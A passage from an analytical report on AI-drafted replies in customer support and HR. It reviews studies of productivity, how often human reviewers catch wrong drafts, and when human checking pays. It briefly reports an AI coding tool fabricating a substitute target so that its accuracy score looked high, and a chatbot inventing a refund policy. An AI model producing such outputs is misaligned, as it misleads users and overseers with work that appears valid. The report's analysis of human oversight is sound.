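Regression to the mean is another possible explanation, which Ni and colleagues don't discuss. It appears whenever someone picks out the best and worst on a noisy measure and then measures them again. For example, 100 equally good support agents might have ratings that average 3.5 in the long run. In any four weeks, some will get cheerful customers and some will get furious ones, so the top 20 might average 3.9 and the bottom 20 might average 3.1. Over the next four weeks, both groups would average about 3.5, because luck in one period doesn't carry over to the next. The bottom group would appear to gain 0.4 and the top group to lose 0.4, although nothing about their work had changed.

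Ratings at Alibaba are noisy enough for this to matter. Individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.8 points, and support agents received only about 37 each in the four weeks before the experiment. Chance would therefore shift a typical agent's average by about 0.3 points in either direction (1.8 ÷ √37), and the middle groups in the table are less than 0.4 points apart.

In a randomised experiment, the lowest-rated staff without AI should rebound as much as the lowest-rated staff with it, so the difference between the two groups is the effect of the AI. Ni and colleagues write that random assignment compares the best-rated staff in this way. But their results table lists controls only for the individual, the day and some conditions on the previous day, and none for how each fifth of staff, grouped by rating, would have changed anyway. Without such a control, the calculation subtracts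 the same average change from every group, so it counts the natural rebound at the bottom and the natural slump at the top as effects of the AI.

The paper also reports how the ratings of staff with AI changed in each group, which allows a rough check. If an effect is the change with AI minus the change without it, then the change without AI follows by subtraction:

| Fifth | Change in rating, staff with AI | Estimated effect | Implied change, staff without AI |
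| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest | +0.80 | +0.81 | −0.02 |
| Second | +0.26 | +0.19 | +0.08 |
| Middle | +0.14 | +0.08 | +0.06 |
| Fourth | +0.03 | −0.02 | +0.05 |
| Highest | −0.16 | −0.28 | +0.12 |

The last column is hard to believe. The lowest-rated staff without AI would have had no rebound at all, and the highest-rated would have improved on an already excellent month. It is much more likely that the estimates are close to the raw changes because the calculation took out roughly the same amount everywhere. (The raw averages and the estimates may weight people differently, so the column is only approximate.)

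The estimated effect of using drafts also looks odd. For the lowest fifth of staff, using a draft in every chat would add 2.14 points to their starting average of 2.18. That would bring them to 4.3, well above the best-rated staff in the company.

The five groups' effects on ratings average about +0.15, whereas the estimate for everyone together is +0.04. This mismatch proves less than the previous one because the groups may have contributed unequal amounts of data. The lowest fifth used drafts in 39% of their chats and everyone else in about 21%, yet the overall rate was 21.5%, so the lowest fifth must have handled far fewer than a fifth of the chats. That would explain the gap, but it would also leave them with fewer ratings each, so chance would affect their averages more.

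This interpretation is based on the published tables, and it could be wrong if the researchers used a control that they did not list. They also write in a footnote, without giving figures, that the results hold when they sort staff by other measures, such as speed. That would answer much of the objection. The simplest way to settle the matter would be to publish how ratings changed in each fifth of the comparison group.

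Regression to the mean doesn't explain the whole pattern. The lowest-rated fifth used the drafts most and had shorter chats. The researchers sorted staff by ratings, not by chat length or repeat contact, so those two measures are less exposed to the problem. Among the best-rated staff, access raised repeat contact by 0.9 percentage points, or nine more returning customers in every thousand chats. That effect is small, and the only significant one among the five groups, but it is harder to attribute to the sorting. Reply speed is more exposed than repeat contact but less than the ratings themselves. An agent who had a quiet month would reply quickly and get good ratings, then look slower when the workload returned to normal.

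The small decline in quality among the best staff at the software company suggests the same thing. Brynjolfsson and colleagues did consider regression to the mean, which would have lowered the number of problems strong staff solved per hour. They found that this number rose among weak, middling and strong staff alike, but they did not run the check on the two quality measures that declined. Quality also slipped among people with more than a year in the job. That comparison doesn't sort anyone by performance, so luck in earlier scores matters less. But the missing control for time in the job could also make these veterans look worse, because the comparison staff include newcomers who are still improving quickly.

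The evidence that weaker and newer staff gain more is good, and it comes from both studies. A small loss among the best staff is plausible, but the −0.283 estimate is probably too large and shouldn't be the reason a company takes the AI assistant away from them. To test for a loss, a company should sort its staff by their ratings in one period, measure the change from a later period, and compare each group with similar staff who don't have the tool.

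### Harder cases and angrier customers

Support agents in the studies so far handled every case that reached them, easy or hard. If software completes the easy cases alone, agents would no longer get a simple address change between two difficult disputes, and newcomers would have fewer simple cases to learn on.

Much of the support for the claim that automation leaves staff with harder work comes from people describing the industry. Value the Markets' *AI shakes up the call center industry*, for example, predicts that staff may need more training as some problems become harder to solve, but it doesn't measure the cases. There is also some evidence that easy work remains. In a survey of 1,000 contact-centre professionals described by Customer Service Manager, many still had large amounts of manual, repetitive work. A company could check by having experts grade the difficulty of a sample of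 cases that reached staff before and after automation.

At the software company, AI suggestions saved the most time on problems that the support agent had rarely seen. If automating the easy cases leaves staff with less routine work, companies could therefore have more reason to give them good drafts.

There is better evidence on emotional load from Alibaba's second experiment, in which staff could take over chats from the software. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* reports that this human help worked much worse when the customer was already upset, partly because the support agents became less engaged after taking over. When the software fails, a support agent takes on an unsolved problem and a customer who is angry about having to explain it again. Some of the poor results must come from the customers, who would have been hard to satisfy in any arrangement. But a company can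 act on the drop in engagement, for instance by handing chats over earlier.

Lee (2026), in *S. Korea*, reports a worker survey in South Korea in which 63.1% of call-centre workers had dealt with customer complaints about AI systems at their workplace. One worker described spending an extra hour after each shift on the paperwork that follows calls. These are workers' own accounts, and they don't show how many complaints there would have been without AI. The usual productivity figures, such as call length, leave out paperwork done after a shift.

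Customers at the software company, by contrast, were more polite, probably because they talked to a person from the beginning and got better replies, whereas the complaints in Korea were about the AI systems themselves.

### Workload, monitoring and job satisfaction

The field studies measured some parts of the workload directly. At the software company, access to the AI assistant shortened the average chat by 3.7 minutes, or around 9%. Chats per hour rose by more, about 15%, because staff also handled more chats at once. Nobody asked them whether this made their day easier or more tiring, but the lower rate of departures suggests that it was at least bearable for newer staff.

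Alibaba surveyed its staff anonymously after the first experiment. About two-thirds agreed that the drafts made their work easier, with similar shares among the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked staff. The two groups differed more on motivation. With the drafts, 71% of the lowest-ranked staff felt more motivated, compared with 61% of the highest-ranked. Staff may answer an employer's survey favorably even when it is anonymous, but the results do not suggest that they felt worse off.

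Surveys by companies that sell contact-centre software need more care. TechIntelPro's *Calabrio Report* (2026), a press release from one such company, Calabrio, describes support agents who find greater purpose in their work but lack confidence with AI. It recommends more training and transparency. *Nearly One-Third of Contact Centre Agents Plan to Quit* reports a survey of 1,000 support agents by another vendor, Verint, in late 2025. Industry estimates cited in Brynjolfsson and colleagues' paper put actual turnover at about 60% a year, well before generative AI became common. Plans to quit and actual turnover are different measures, but the Verint result is little evidence that AI has made the job worse.

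AI can also affect staff who never see a draft, because employers use it to monitor them and plan their shifts. OPB's *How algorithms wreaked havoc with these workers' schedules and cut their pay* (2026) reports on telephone interpreters at LanguageLine Solutions, whose working hours became more intense. Critics had accused its parent company, the call-centre operator Teleperformance, of trying to surveil home workers, and Teleperformance later reached an agreement on surveillance with a federation of unions. Interpreters aren't support agents, and the trouble came from scheduling software, not an AI assistant, but many large companies outsource their support to operators like Teleperformance.

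An older union survey also found differences between types of tool. In a 2023 statement that drew on this survey of call-centre workers in the Communications Workers of America, a US union, Salaam linked AI tools to faster work, more monitoring and discipline, more stress and lower job satisfaction. Most respondents thought automated feedback tools increased their stress. But the survey did not find these problems with every type of AI tool. Members of a union that is campaigning on the subject may be readier to report harm, just as a vendor's customers may be readier to report benefits.

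How managers use the data probably matters a great deal. *Making call center jobs better*, an earlier survey report, found less stress where managers used monitoring to train people and more where they used it to discipline them. This is a correlation, and the two groups of workplaces may differ in many other ways. An AI assistant like Alibaba's can record which drafts a person used, how long they hesitated and when they turned to another chat. Managers could use these records to find out why a support agent's customers keep having to contact support again, or just as easily to rank staff each day by how often they ignored the AI. Some unions have negotiated limits on such uses. According to an article by the DeGroote School of Business at McMaster University in Canada, one agreement forbids employers to track calls by searching for keywords, and others limit managers' use of performance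 data to punish staff.

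## Do reviewers catch the AI's mistakes?

Managers could also use these records to find out whether staff ignore the AI when it is wrong. Draft review depends on staff doing so, but time savings and customer ratings don't measure it.

### How wrong drafts reach users

The number of wrong drafts that reach users depends on how often the drafts are wrong and how often the reviewer sends a wrong one. If 20 of every 100 drafts are wrong and the reviewer sends a quarter of those, 5 wrong drafts go out, and halving either rate would halve that number.

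To know how far it can rely on a draft that has passed review, a company also needs to know how many good drafts the reviewer sends:

wrong share of sent drafts = (*e* × *m*) ÷ (*e* × *m* + (1 − *e*) × *s*)

Here *e* is the share of drafts that are wrong, *m* is the share of wrong drafts that the reviewer sends, and *s* is the share of right drafts that the reviewer sends.

Suppose a busy reviewer sends every other draft without reading any of them. Then *m* and *s* are both 50%, and if 20% of the drafts are wrong, 20% of the sent ones are wrong too. This reviewer rejects half of everything and may look careful, but the drafts that go out are no better than the drafts that came in. Review improves them only if *m* is lower than *s*. (The formula leaves out the replies that staff type themselves after rejecting a draft, which have errors of their own.)

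### At Alibaba, staff used mismatched drafts almost as often

Alibaba's first experiment gives a rough idea of *m* and *s* in live work. At the end of each chat, the support agent must record the type of issue, such as a refund or an exchange. Ni and colleagues used keywords to identify the type of issue each draft was about, then checked whether it matched the type the agent recorded.

Across all staff with access, support agents adopted 22.8% of the matched drafts and 19.1% of the mismatched ones. The table shows the lowest-rated and highest-rated fifths of staff, and what their habits would mean if 20 of every 100 drafts were mismatched:

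| | Lowest-rated fifth | Highest-rated fifth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Matched drafts adopted | 40.4% | 19.7% |
| Mismatched drafts adopted | 37.0% | 15.5% |
| Per 100 drafts: matched and adopted | 32.3 | 15.8 |
| Per 100 drafts: mismatched and adopted | 7.4 | 3.1 |
| Mismatched share of adopted drafts | 18.6% | 16.4% |

Review would therefore lower the share of mismatched drafts from 20% to 18.6% in one group and to 16.4% in the other. The highest-rated staff would send fewer than half as many mismatched drafts as the lowest-rated, but mainly because they send fewer drafts of any kind. If managers pressed them to use the AI assistant more, much of that protection might disappear.

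The 20% figure is only an example. Overall adoption was 21.5%, about a third of the way from the adoption rate for matched drafts to the rate for mismatched ones, so about a third of all drafts must have been mismatched. That would mean roughly 30% of the adopted drafts were mismatched.

The 30% figure includes drafts that were not necessarily wrong. Nearly a quarter of all drafts were general messages, such as an offer of help or a note on delivery progress, and the researchers counted these as mismatches unless it was the customer's first contact. They also counted the 7% of drafts they could not classify. Sending such drafts may be sensible, so staff may be better at spotting real errors than these figures suggest. Staff also edited about a fifth of the drafts they adopted, and some of those edits may have corrected the mistake.

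Other weaknesses in the measure make staff look better than they are. Most chats were about refunds, so a draft can match on "refund" and still propose the wrong next step. The support agent also records the category after seeing the draft. Someone who accepts a draft about an exchange may then record the case as an exchange, so a possible mistake counts as a match.

These data cannot provide a detection rate. Ni and colleagues conclude that staff did not accept drafts indiscriminately, but a gap of about four percentage points only weakly supports that. Whether a support agent liked using drafts made far more difference than whether a draft fitted the case.

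Staff took six to eight seconds to accept or reject a draft, which also suggests that they did little checking. That is enough time to see whether two lines of text fit what the customer has just written, but hardly enough to open the order and compare the draft with the written procedure. Ni and colleagues infer from the highest-ranked staff's complaints about accuracy that these staff often verified drafts before using them, but the decision times show no sign of this.

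### Writing HR answers with hallucinated drafts

A laboratory study of HR questions gives a clearer test because the researchers knew which drafts were wrong. Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2025), most of them at IBM, recruited 34 people from their own company for *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation*. About a quarter of the participants worked in HR.

The participants were writing example answers to train an HR support model, so no employee was waiting for a reply. In each of their eight tasks, they saw an HR policy document of about 550 words, a conversation ending with an employee's question, and an AI draft of the next reply. They could use the draft, edit it or write their own answer. They were warned that the AI might be wrong and told to check the draft against the document.

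Four of the eight drafts were hallucinations. The researchers went through 302 conversations and picked these four from the output of a 2022 language model and a version of it trained for this kind of dialogue. They looked for drafts that seemed relevant to the question but had no support in the document. In one task, an employee asked about booking a hotel for a private trip. The draft said the employee could use the corporate credit card, but the policy required a personal one.

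Four authors then scored the final answers with six yes-or-no questions about faithfulness to the document, accuracy and completeness. They compared each answer with a reference answer the team had agreed on. A separate question covered whether the participant had used any of the AI's text.

Participants used the AI's text in 91.6% of tasks with a sound draft and in 13.3% of tasks with a hallucinated one. If 20% of drafts were wrong and reviewers behaved like this, only about 3.5% of the drafts they used would be wrong, which is far better than the Alibaba figures suggest.

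The conditions were also far better for catching mistakes. The right document was on the screen, it was short, and the participants had been told to check it. The study was planned to take half an hour, which allowed nearly four minutes per task. Even so, 12 of the 34 participants used a hallucinated draft at least once. Across all eight tasks, those 12 scored around 35 points out of 48, compared with about 43 for the rest.

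### Did the hallucinations make the answers worse?

Answers scored an average of 5.77 out of 6 when the draft was sound and 4.34 when it was hallucinated, a difference much too large to be chance. Ashktorab and colleagues conclude that hallucinations reduce quality. But copying can explain only part of the drop, because participants used the hallucinated text in just 13.3% of those tasks. Even if every copied answer had scored zero, the other answers would have averaged only about 5.0 (4.34 ÷ 0.867). So people who rejected the bad draft also wrote weaker answers than people who had a good one.

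Not having a good draft may explain some of this, and differences between the questions probably contributed too. Every participant saw the same four questions with hallucinated drafts and the same four with sound ones, so the study cannot separate the effect of a bad draft from that of a hard question. Some of the questions with bad drafts look hard. For example, one employee asked how many days of maternity leave she would get, and the reference answer was that the writer didn't know and she should ask her manager. People and language models often find that kind of answer difficult to give.

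The researchers could have solved this by giving half of the participants a sound draft for a question and the other half a hallucinated draft for the same question. A third group with no draft would have shown whether a bad draft is worse than none. For a company deciding whether to show drafts at all, that comparison matters more than the one the researchers made.

### Making people think first

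The study also tested three cognitive forcing functions, which are steps that interrupt people so that they think before they accept a suggestion. Each participant had one of them, and it appeared in half of their tasks:

- With "Formulate", participants wrote their own answer before they could see the AI's draft.
- With "Read First", they saw the policy document before the rest of the task.
- With "Highlight", coloured shading marked the sentences in the document that were closest in meaning to the draft.

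None of the three steps significantly reduced the use of hallucinated drafts or the loss of quality that came with them. The paper's introduction says the steps improved quality overall, but the p-value for that claim is 0.079. If the steps had no effect, about 8% of such studies would still find a difference at least as large. The results are a reason not to count on these steps, but they don't show that the steps are useless, because only about 11 people used each one and the study could have missed a useful effect.

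Participants' comments help explain why the steps may have failed. Some complained that the shading nearly always missed the passage with the answer. This problem is predictable because the method shades sentences that resemble the draft. If the draft is about the wrong rule, the shading leads the reader to that rule too.

Writing an answer first didn't always protect people either. One participant first replied that they did not have the information, then saw the hallucinated draft and changed the answer to follow it. Others kept the AI's wrong sentence and added the right one. In the hotel task, one such reply allowed the corporate card and then told the employee to pay with a personal card. Studies of AI advice usually have people accept or reject a recommendation, so they have no category for an answer that does both. A support desk would probably record such a reply as an edited draft,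 which looks like evidence of careful review.

Making people write their own answer first may lead them to use the AI's text more once that step is removed. When it was switched off, people in the Formulate group used the AI's text in 61% of tasks, compared with 42% in the Highlight group. The difference has a p-value of 0.09, so this effect is only a possibility. Ashktorab and colleagues suggest that people who had just written answers from scratch were glad to let the AI do the next one.

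The study also casts some doubt on how support desks count the use of drafts. Participants could press a button to copy the AI's text. The raters found AI text in 142 of the 272 final answers, but for 45 of those, the participant had never pressed the button. Alibaba's count could likewise miss support agents who retype a draft's content, including its mistakes.

### Suggestions change what reviewers think is right

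Reviewers can reject a hallucination more easily when a document contains the correct answer. Many support decisions need more judgement, such as whether a message is a complaint or a reason counts as urgent. The closest evidence on these decisions comes from people who label text for research.

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 online workers sort excerpts from recorded community discussions into themes, such as the reasons people gave for getting vaccinated. Five people labelled each excerpt. Some worked alone, and others saw labels suggested by a language model, shown as a list, as a list marked as coming from AI, or already highlighted on the screen.

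In the main set of excerpts, a majority of people working alone chose about 40% of the labels the model would have suggested. When people could see the suggestions, the majority chose 81% to 87% of them. Telling people the suggestions came from AI made little difference. The share of labels that all five people chose rose from 8% to 38% when the labels were already highlighted.

The model's suggestions could change a study's conclusions. People working alone found 4 cases of "basing decisions on data" in 200 excerpts, which made it one of the rarest reasons for vaccination. They found 19 when they saw the suggestions.

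These tasks had no single correct answer, so the shift towards the model's labels is not necessarily a shift towards error. But it makes agreement between a reviewer and a model poor evidence that the model is right. Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4 using each set of labels as the answer key. On a scale from 0 to 1, it scored 0.47 against labels from people working alone and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. A company that measures its AI assistant's accuracy by the share of drafts reviewers approve will probably overestimate it for the same reason. Adding a second reviewer who sees the same draft doesn't solve the problem, because the draft influences both reviewers.

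GPT-4's suggestions did not save time. People took 54 seconds per excerpt without them and 66 to 79 seconds with them, though some of the extra time may have been spent answering an additional question about how helpful the suggestions were. People who saw suggestions felt more confident and thought they understood the task better, but they failed the attention checks about as often as everyone else. So a reviewer's confidence is a weak guide to whether the review helped.

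### Better drafts may get less attention

So far the calculation has treated the reviewer's miss rate as fixed, but it may rise as the AI improves. According to Ni and colleagues, Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), a field experiment with HR recruiters, found that workers often put in less effort as their AI tools got better. Recruiters judge applicants and do not answer policy questions, so this is indirect evidence for a help desk. Still, a support agent who has read 200 good drafts in a row may see little reason to read the next one closely.

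In the first example, 20% of drafts were wrong and the reviewer sent a quarter of those, so 5 wrong drafts went out for every 100 the AI wrote. If a new model halved the errors to 10%, but the reviewer checked less carefully and sent half of the wrong drafts, users would still get 5 for every 100. The company would see its adoption rate rise and might well conclude that the service had improved.

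Knowing the subject should help reviewers notice mistakes, as long as they check the AI's work. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) watched 20 professionals spend half an hour on a data analysis with an AI coding tool. The task was to predict which employees would leave a company, but the data did not record who had left, as the instructions pointed out. Without intervention, the AI made up a substitute for the missing record from some of the figures in the data and then predicted that substitute from the same figures, so its high accuracy score was meaningless.

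Eleven of the 20 participants handed in work with this flaw. Those who delegated more to the AI completed more of the task but were more likely to submit an invalid analysis. Participants with more expertise more often broke the problem down and questioned the output, and they finished less of the task in the time available. Those who trusted the AI more felt more confident and satisfied, but their work was no better. Because the study had only 20 participants, the researchers treat these findings as ideas to test.

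The task is very different from customer support, but the flaw resembles the out-of-date leave article in Ines's case. The finished text looks right, and only someone who asks where the answer came from will find the problem. A company that sends drafts to its newest staff, because drafts speed up their work the most, may be giving the review to the people least able to do it.

### Which aids help, and how long do they take?

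When a reviewer has only a few seconds, the information the AI assistant shows beside the draft matters. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared three kinds of supporting information in an experiment with 162 online participants in the United States. Each person judged 15 AI answers about details in three news articles on wildlife conservation, such as where a study took place or what it found. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. The researchers had asked a language model to produce these plausible-sounding mistakes.

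One group could open the full article. Another saw only the three paragraphs whose words best matched the answer. The third saw only an explanation written by a language model. The first two columns of figures below come from the paper, and the others follow from its results:

| Supporting information | Seconds per answer | Overall accuracy | Wrong answers caught | Right answers rejected | Wrong share of accepted answers |
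| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full article | 45.8 | 85.7% | 74% | 9% | 11% |
| Three passages | 33.0 | 83.1% | 81% | 16% | 9% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | 41% | 2% | 21% |

(People accepted 71.5%, 64.7% and 86.5% of the answers in the three groups. Accepting a wrong answer raises the acceptance rate and lowers accuracy, so with 30% of answers wrong, the share of wrong answers accepted is (acceptance − accuracy + 0.3) ÷ 0.6. The results are approximate.)

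People given the AI explanation were the fastest and missed more than half of the wrong answers. They were as confident in their judgements as the other groups and had more trust in the AI that produced the answers. Irons and colleagues connect this with older research on automation. People judge information for themselves when a tool only gathers it, but a tool that also recommends a decision encourages them to stop thinking about the problem.

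This was a harsh test of explanations, though. The researchers told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct, but they had instructed that AI to justify the answer. It sometimes objected anyway. An AI instructed to look for mistakes, or to argue both for and against the answer, might help people much more. The finding applies most to products where a model explains its own draft, since that explanation isn't an independent check either.

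Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, so on that measure alone the explanation would look like a good choice. Overall accuracy is even more misleading when errors are rare. If only 5% of the answers were wrong and people behaved as they did here, it would be about 90% with the article, 84% with the passages and 95% with the explanation, even though the explanation group caught the fewest errors. Someone who accepted every answer without reading it would also score 95%. A company therefore has to measure the share of wrong drafts caught separately from the share of right ones rejected.

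Passages seem the best choice for checking simple facts. People took 13 seconds less with them than with the full article and caught at least as many errors, although they also rejected more right answers. For answers that listed or summarised several points, as many HR answers do, people were somewhat less accurate with passages than with the article. This difference could be chance, but a real one would make sense, because a short extract can leave out an exception. For example, a paragraph that gives the number of weeks of adoption leave would seem to fully support Ines's draft, even if the next paragraph excluded a partner's child. A sensible design would show the passages first, each with a link that opens the full article at the same place.

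Warnings about doubtful answers are another option. Irons and colleagues mention earlier research in which people trusted an AI less, and judged its answers more accurately, when it expressed uncertainty. A general reminder is probably too weak, because everyone in the HR study had one and a third of them still used a hallucinated draft. Ashktorab and colleagues recommend forcing people to stop and think only when the AI has low confidence in its draft. This would save time but miss cases where the AI is confident and wrong.

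Making people answer before they see the AI's advice has worked better in other settings. According to Ashktorab and colleagues, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found that this and other forcing functions reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, though people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best. Choosing an option takes only a moment, but writing a reply is most of a support agent's job, so an agent who has to write every answer before seeing the AI's draft saves no writing time. The step might suit a small sample of cases, or new staff who are still learning the rules. The HR study logged task times but did not publish them, so it doesn't show how much time the step adds.

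Staff in a fast chat have little time for any of these aids, as a rough calculation shows. Checking an answer against passages took 33 seconds, around 26 seconds longer than Alibaba's staff spent on a draft. Staff used drafts in 21.5% of chats, so checking each of those drafts that carefully would have added about 5.6 seconds to the average chat (0.215 × 26). Access to the drafts shortened the average chat by 5.7 seconds. The tasks are different, so the close match is a coincidence, but careful checking at Alibaba could plausibly have taken as much time as the drafts saved. An HR desk that answers within a day and deals with fewer but more serious mistakes has more time for checking.

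### Measuring detection in live support

The three field studies of AI drafts in customer support did not plant errors and count how many the staff caught. The laboratory figures are a poor substitute and are probably too optimistic. Half of the drafts in the HR study and 30% of the answers in the comparison of aids were wrong. People who see a mistake every few minutes have more reason to stay alert than a support agent whose AI assistant is nearly always right. Irons and colleagues also excluded people who had not opened the supporting information, which busy staff can skip.

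A company could measure its own miss rate without planting any mistakes. Experts would judge a random sample of the AI's drafts without seeing what the support agents did with them, and the company would then look up which drafts were sent. This would give all three numbers in the formula. The experts should work out the right answer before they read each draft, or the draft will influence them too.

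The drawback is that the sample must be large if the AI makes few mistakes. If 5% of drafts are wrong, 1,000 expert judgements would find about 50 wrong drafts, and the estimated share that reviewers miss could still be off by 14 percentage points in either direction. Planting errors in drafts would give a more precise estimate and take less expert time. When a support agent presses "send" on a planted draft, the software could stop it from reaching the customer and ask the agent for a new reply. Staff should know that such tests take place, though knowing may make them more careful than usual. The planted errors would also have to resemble the AI's real ones, because a reviewer who spots an absurd refund policy may still miss a leave rule that went out of date last month.

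## When does human checking pay for itself, and what happens without it?

A company that knows its miss rate still has to decide whether review is worth the money. It can compare the time staff spend on replies when they have drafts to the time they would spend writing every reply themselves. It can also compare the cost of a check to the cost of the errors it prevents.

### When drafts save time

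Suppose a support agent takes *w* seconds to write a reply without help and *r* seconds to read a draft. The agent accepts a share *a* of the drafts and spends *e* seconds writing a replacement for each of the others. The agent reads every draft but rewrites only the rejected ones, so drafts save time on average when

*r* + (1 − *a*) × *e* < *w*

If writing and rewriting both take 60 seconds and reading takes 10, checking drafts saves time only when 10 + 60 × (1 − *a*) is less than 60. The agent must accept more than one draft in six, or about 17%. When rewriting takes as long as writing (*e* = *w*), the rule shortens to *a* > *r* ÷ *w*.

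If staff need to accept only one in six drafts to break even on time, a tool can save time even though they reject most of its drafts. But the share they need to accept rises quickly if they read carefully. People in the experiment by Irons and colleagues took 33 seconds to check an answer against three passages. At that pace, staff would have to accept 55% of drafts to break even.

Alibaba's staff took about 7 seconds to decide on a draft and used one in 21.5% of chats. By the same rule, a draft saved time only if the reply would otherwise have taken more than half a minute to write (7 ÷ 0.215). Staff typed for 105 seconds in a whole chat, so many of their messages must have taken less time than that to write. This fits the finding that the drafts did not significantly reduce typing time.

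Replacing a rejected draft may take less or more time than writing a reply from scratch. If the draft still contains a usable sentence or a link to the right article, the replacement might take only 45 seconds. Drafts would then save time even if the agent never accepted one, because 10 + 45 is less than 60. If a bad draft sends the agent to the wrong procedure first, the replacement might take 80 seconds, and the agent would have to accept more than 37.5% of drafts for them to save time. A company can measure the effect fairly by withholding the draft in a random share of chats and comparing total times with and without drafts. Timing only the replies that follow a rejection would not be a fair test, since staff probably reject more drafts in difficult cases.

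This rule does not account for quality. A support agent who sends every draft without reading it has a reading time of zero and an acceptance rate of 100%, and so saves the most time.

### When a check is worth its cost

Let *p* be the share of AI answers that are wrong, *d* the chance that a reviewer catches a wrong one, *C* the cost of an error that nobody catches, and *k* the cost of one check. Checking pays when

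*p* × *d* × *C* > *k*

A 10-second check by a reviewer who costs $30 an hour costs 8.3 cents. If 2% of the answers are wrong and the reviewer catches half of those, 100 checks cost $8.33 and prevent one error, so checking pays for itself once an uncaught error costs more than that. A vague reply about a late parcel probably costs less, but a wrong promise of sixteen weeks' paid leave costs far more.

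The rule holds only if reviewers never turn a right answer into a wrong one. Suppose they do this to 1% of right answers. Since 98 of every 100 answers were already right, 100 checks prevent 1 error and cause 0.98. If both kinds of error cost the same, checking pays only when an error costs more than about $417. So when the AI is usually right, even a small rate of harmful edits can cancel most of the benefit of checking.

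Better AI also makes each check harder to justify. If the error rate falls to 1%, the break-even cost of an error doubles to about $17. If reviewers then relax and catch only a quarter of the errors, it doubles again to about $33.

*C* is the hardest of these numbers to estimate. Air Canada had to refund a customer $880 after its chatbot made up a refund policy (Ivanova, 2025, *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*). If one in 100 wrong answers cost that much and the rest cost nothing, the average would be $8.80, just enough to pay for the 10-second check. But checking only the answers about refunds would make more sense.

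Air Canada also argued that it was not responsible for what the chatbot had told the customer. If it had won, the customer would have lost $880 and the airline nothing. A company that counts only its own losses will therefore check too little when customers or employees pay for the errors. This matters in HR because an employee who plans a family budget around a wrong answer may have no claim against anyone.

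Errors also repeat. If an outdated article would lead to the same wrong answer 500 times, an auditor who finds the error once and corrects the article prevents every later repeat. The formula treats each error as a separate event, so it undervalues this kind of audit.

### From an average to a threshold

A company doesn't have to check either everything or nothing, because some answers are riskier than others. Applied to a single case, the second rule says to check when the chance of error is above *k* ÷ (*d* × *C*). With an 8.3-cent check that catches half the errors, this gives:

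| Cost of an uncaught error | Check when the chance of error is above | Let the software act alone when its reliability is above |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $2 | 8.3% | 91.7% |
| $20 | 0.83% | 99.2% |
| $200 | 0.083% | 99.9% |

This is the reasoning behind selective automation, and it shows why using one threshold for every kind of action is a poor choice. In practice, nobody knows the true chance of error in a given case, so the software has to estimate it.

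### How T-Tech hands work over to software

The system that Borovkov and colleagues built at the company T-Tech makes this estimate with a second model. It works in a bank's support chat, where staff search for the right procedure, click through its screens, fill in forms, write to the customer and close the case. The company hands this work over in stages:

1. Software records what support agents do for a week or longer, including the chat, the state of the screen and every click. A fairly small language model learns from these records to predict the next action.
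2. The model starts to propose actions in live cases, and a support agent accepts or corrects the critical ones, such as sending a message.
3. A second model, called the critic, learns from those decisions. It reads the case and the proposed action and gives a score between 0 and 1 for how likely a support agent would be to accept it.
4. The system carries out a critical action if the score reaches a threshold and passes control to a support agent if it doesn't. At first, a support agent still reviews the final step of every case.
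5. Once the results look good enough, the company removes that last review, and the software can complete whole cases alone.

To set the threshold, the company chooses a target. For example, support agents should be willing to accept at least 90% of the critical actions that the critic lets through. The team finds a threshold that meets this target on past feedback, then adjusts it in live use.

A 90% target for each critical action can still leave many cases with an unacceptable action, because a case may need several. If a case needs five, and each has an independent 90% chance of being acceptable, only 59% of cases would be acceptable throughout (0.9⁵). This is a good reason to spend a while reviewing how cases end as well as the individual steps.

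Support agents sometimes reject acceptable suggestions. Borovkov and colleagues studied 9,370 rejections from four days and had people read a sample of each type. They estimate that about 37% of the rejected suggestions were acceptable, and that the agent had only wanted a softer tone, an optional extra check or another permitted route. About 43% were model errors. In another 7%, the model couldn't see or do what was needed, for instance because the customer had sent a picture.

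The critic learns from this mixed feedback and is only moderately good. In a test on past cases, support agents had accepted 74.7% of the actions it approved, compared with 70.8% when the first model's own confidence was used instead. A high threshold can raise this precision by letting fewer actions through, but the critic alone would be a weak safeguard.

The company has therefore added other safeguards. Each type of problem has its own pair of models, and rare types still need human approval because they produce too little feedback to train a reliable critic. If warning signs such as returning customers or low satisfaction get worse for one type of problem, support agents go back to approving the system's critical actions on it.

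The paper is not entirely clear about how much the software may do alone. Its ethical statement lists sending messages among the high-risk actions that require explicit human approval, but in the last stage it describes, the software may carry out any critical action that the critic approves. The statement may refer to the earlier stages, since a support chat could hardly run from start to finish without sending a message.

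### Staff accept clicks more readily than words

While people still approved each critical action, the acceptance rate depended heavily on the type of action:

| Proposed action | Accepted by support agents |
| --- | --- |
| Transfer the chat | 91.7% |
| Click a control | 86.7% |
| Close the chat | 84.8% |
| Send a message | 50.8% |

By the first break-even rule, a 50.8% acceptance rate for messages saves time if reading a draft takes less than about half as long as writing one, which is likely for anything longer than a sentence. The low rate also makes the messages seem wrong more often than they were, because people reword messages to suit their taste but have no similar reason to change a click.

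The system's suggestions to close a chat deserve more suspicion than the 84.8% figure alone would justify. In a fifth of all rejections, the system suggested closing the chat but the support agent carried on working. A reviewer can correct this mistake in a few seconds, but without one the customer has to come back and start again.

### Three live tests

Borovkov and colleagues compared the finished system with three other arrangements. In each test, they randomly assigned customers to two groups, and the same pool of support agents took over the difficult cases in both.

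| Compared with | Customers per group | Days | Active time per customer, before and after | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Support agents alone | 15,500 | 7 | 227 → 139 seconds | 39% |
| An older scripted chatbot, with support agents behind it | 77,000 | 32 | 125 → 105 seconds | 16% |
| The same system, with a mandatory final confirmation | 17,000 | 7 | 188 → 150 seconds | 20% |

(The paper gives the last reduction as 25%. The saving of 37.5 seconds is 20% of the original 188 seconds but 25% of the new 150 seconds, so the authors probably divided by the wrong figure. Their margin of error, from 23% to 28%, seems to have the same problem.)

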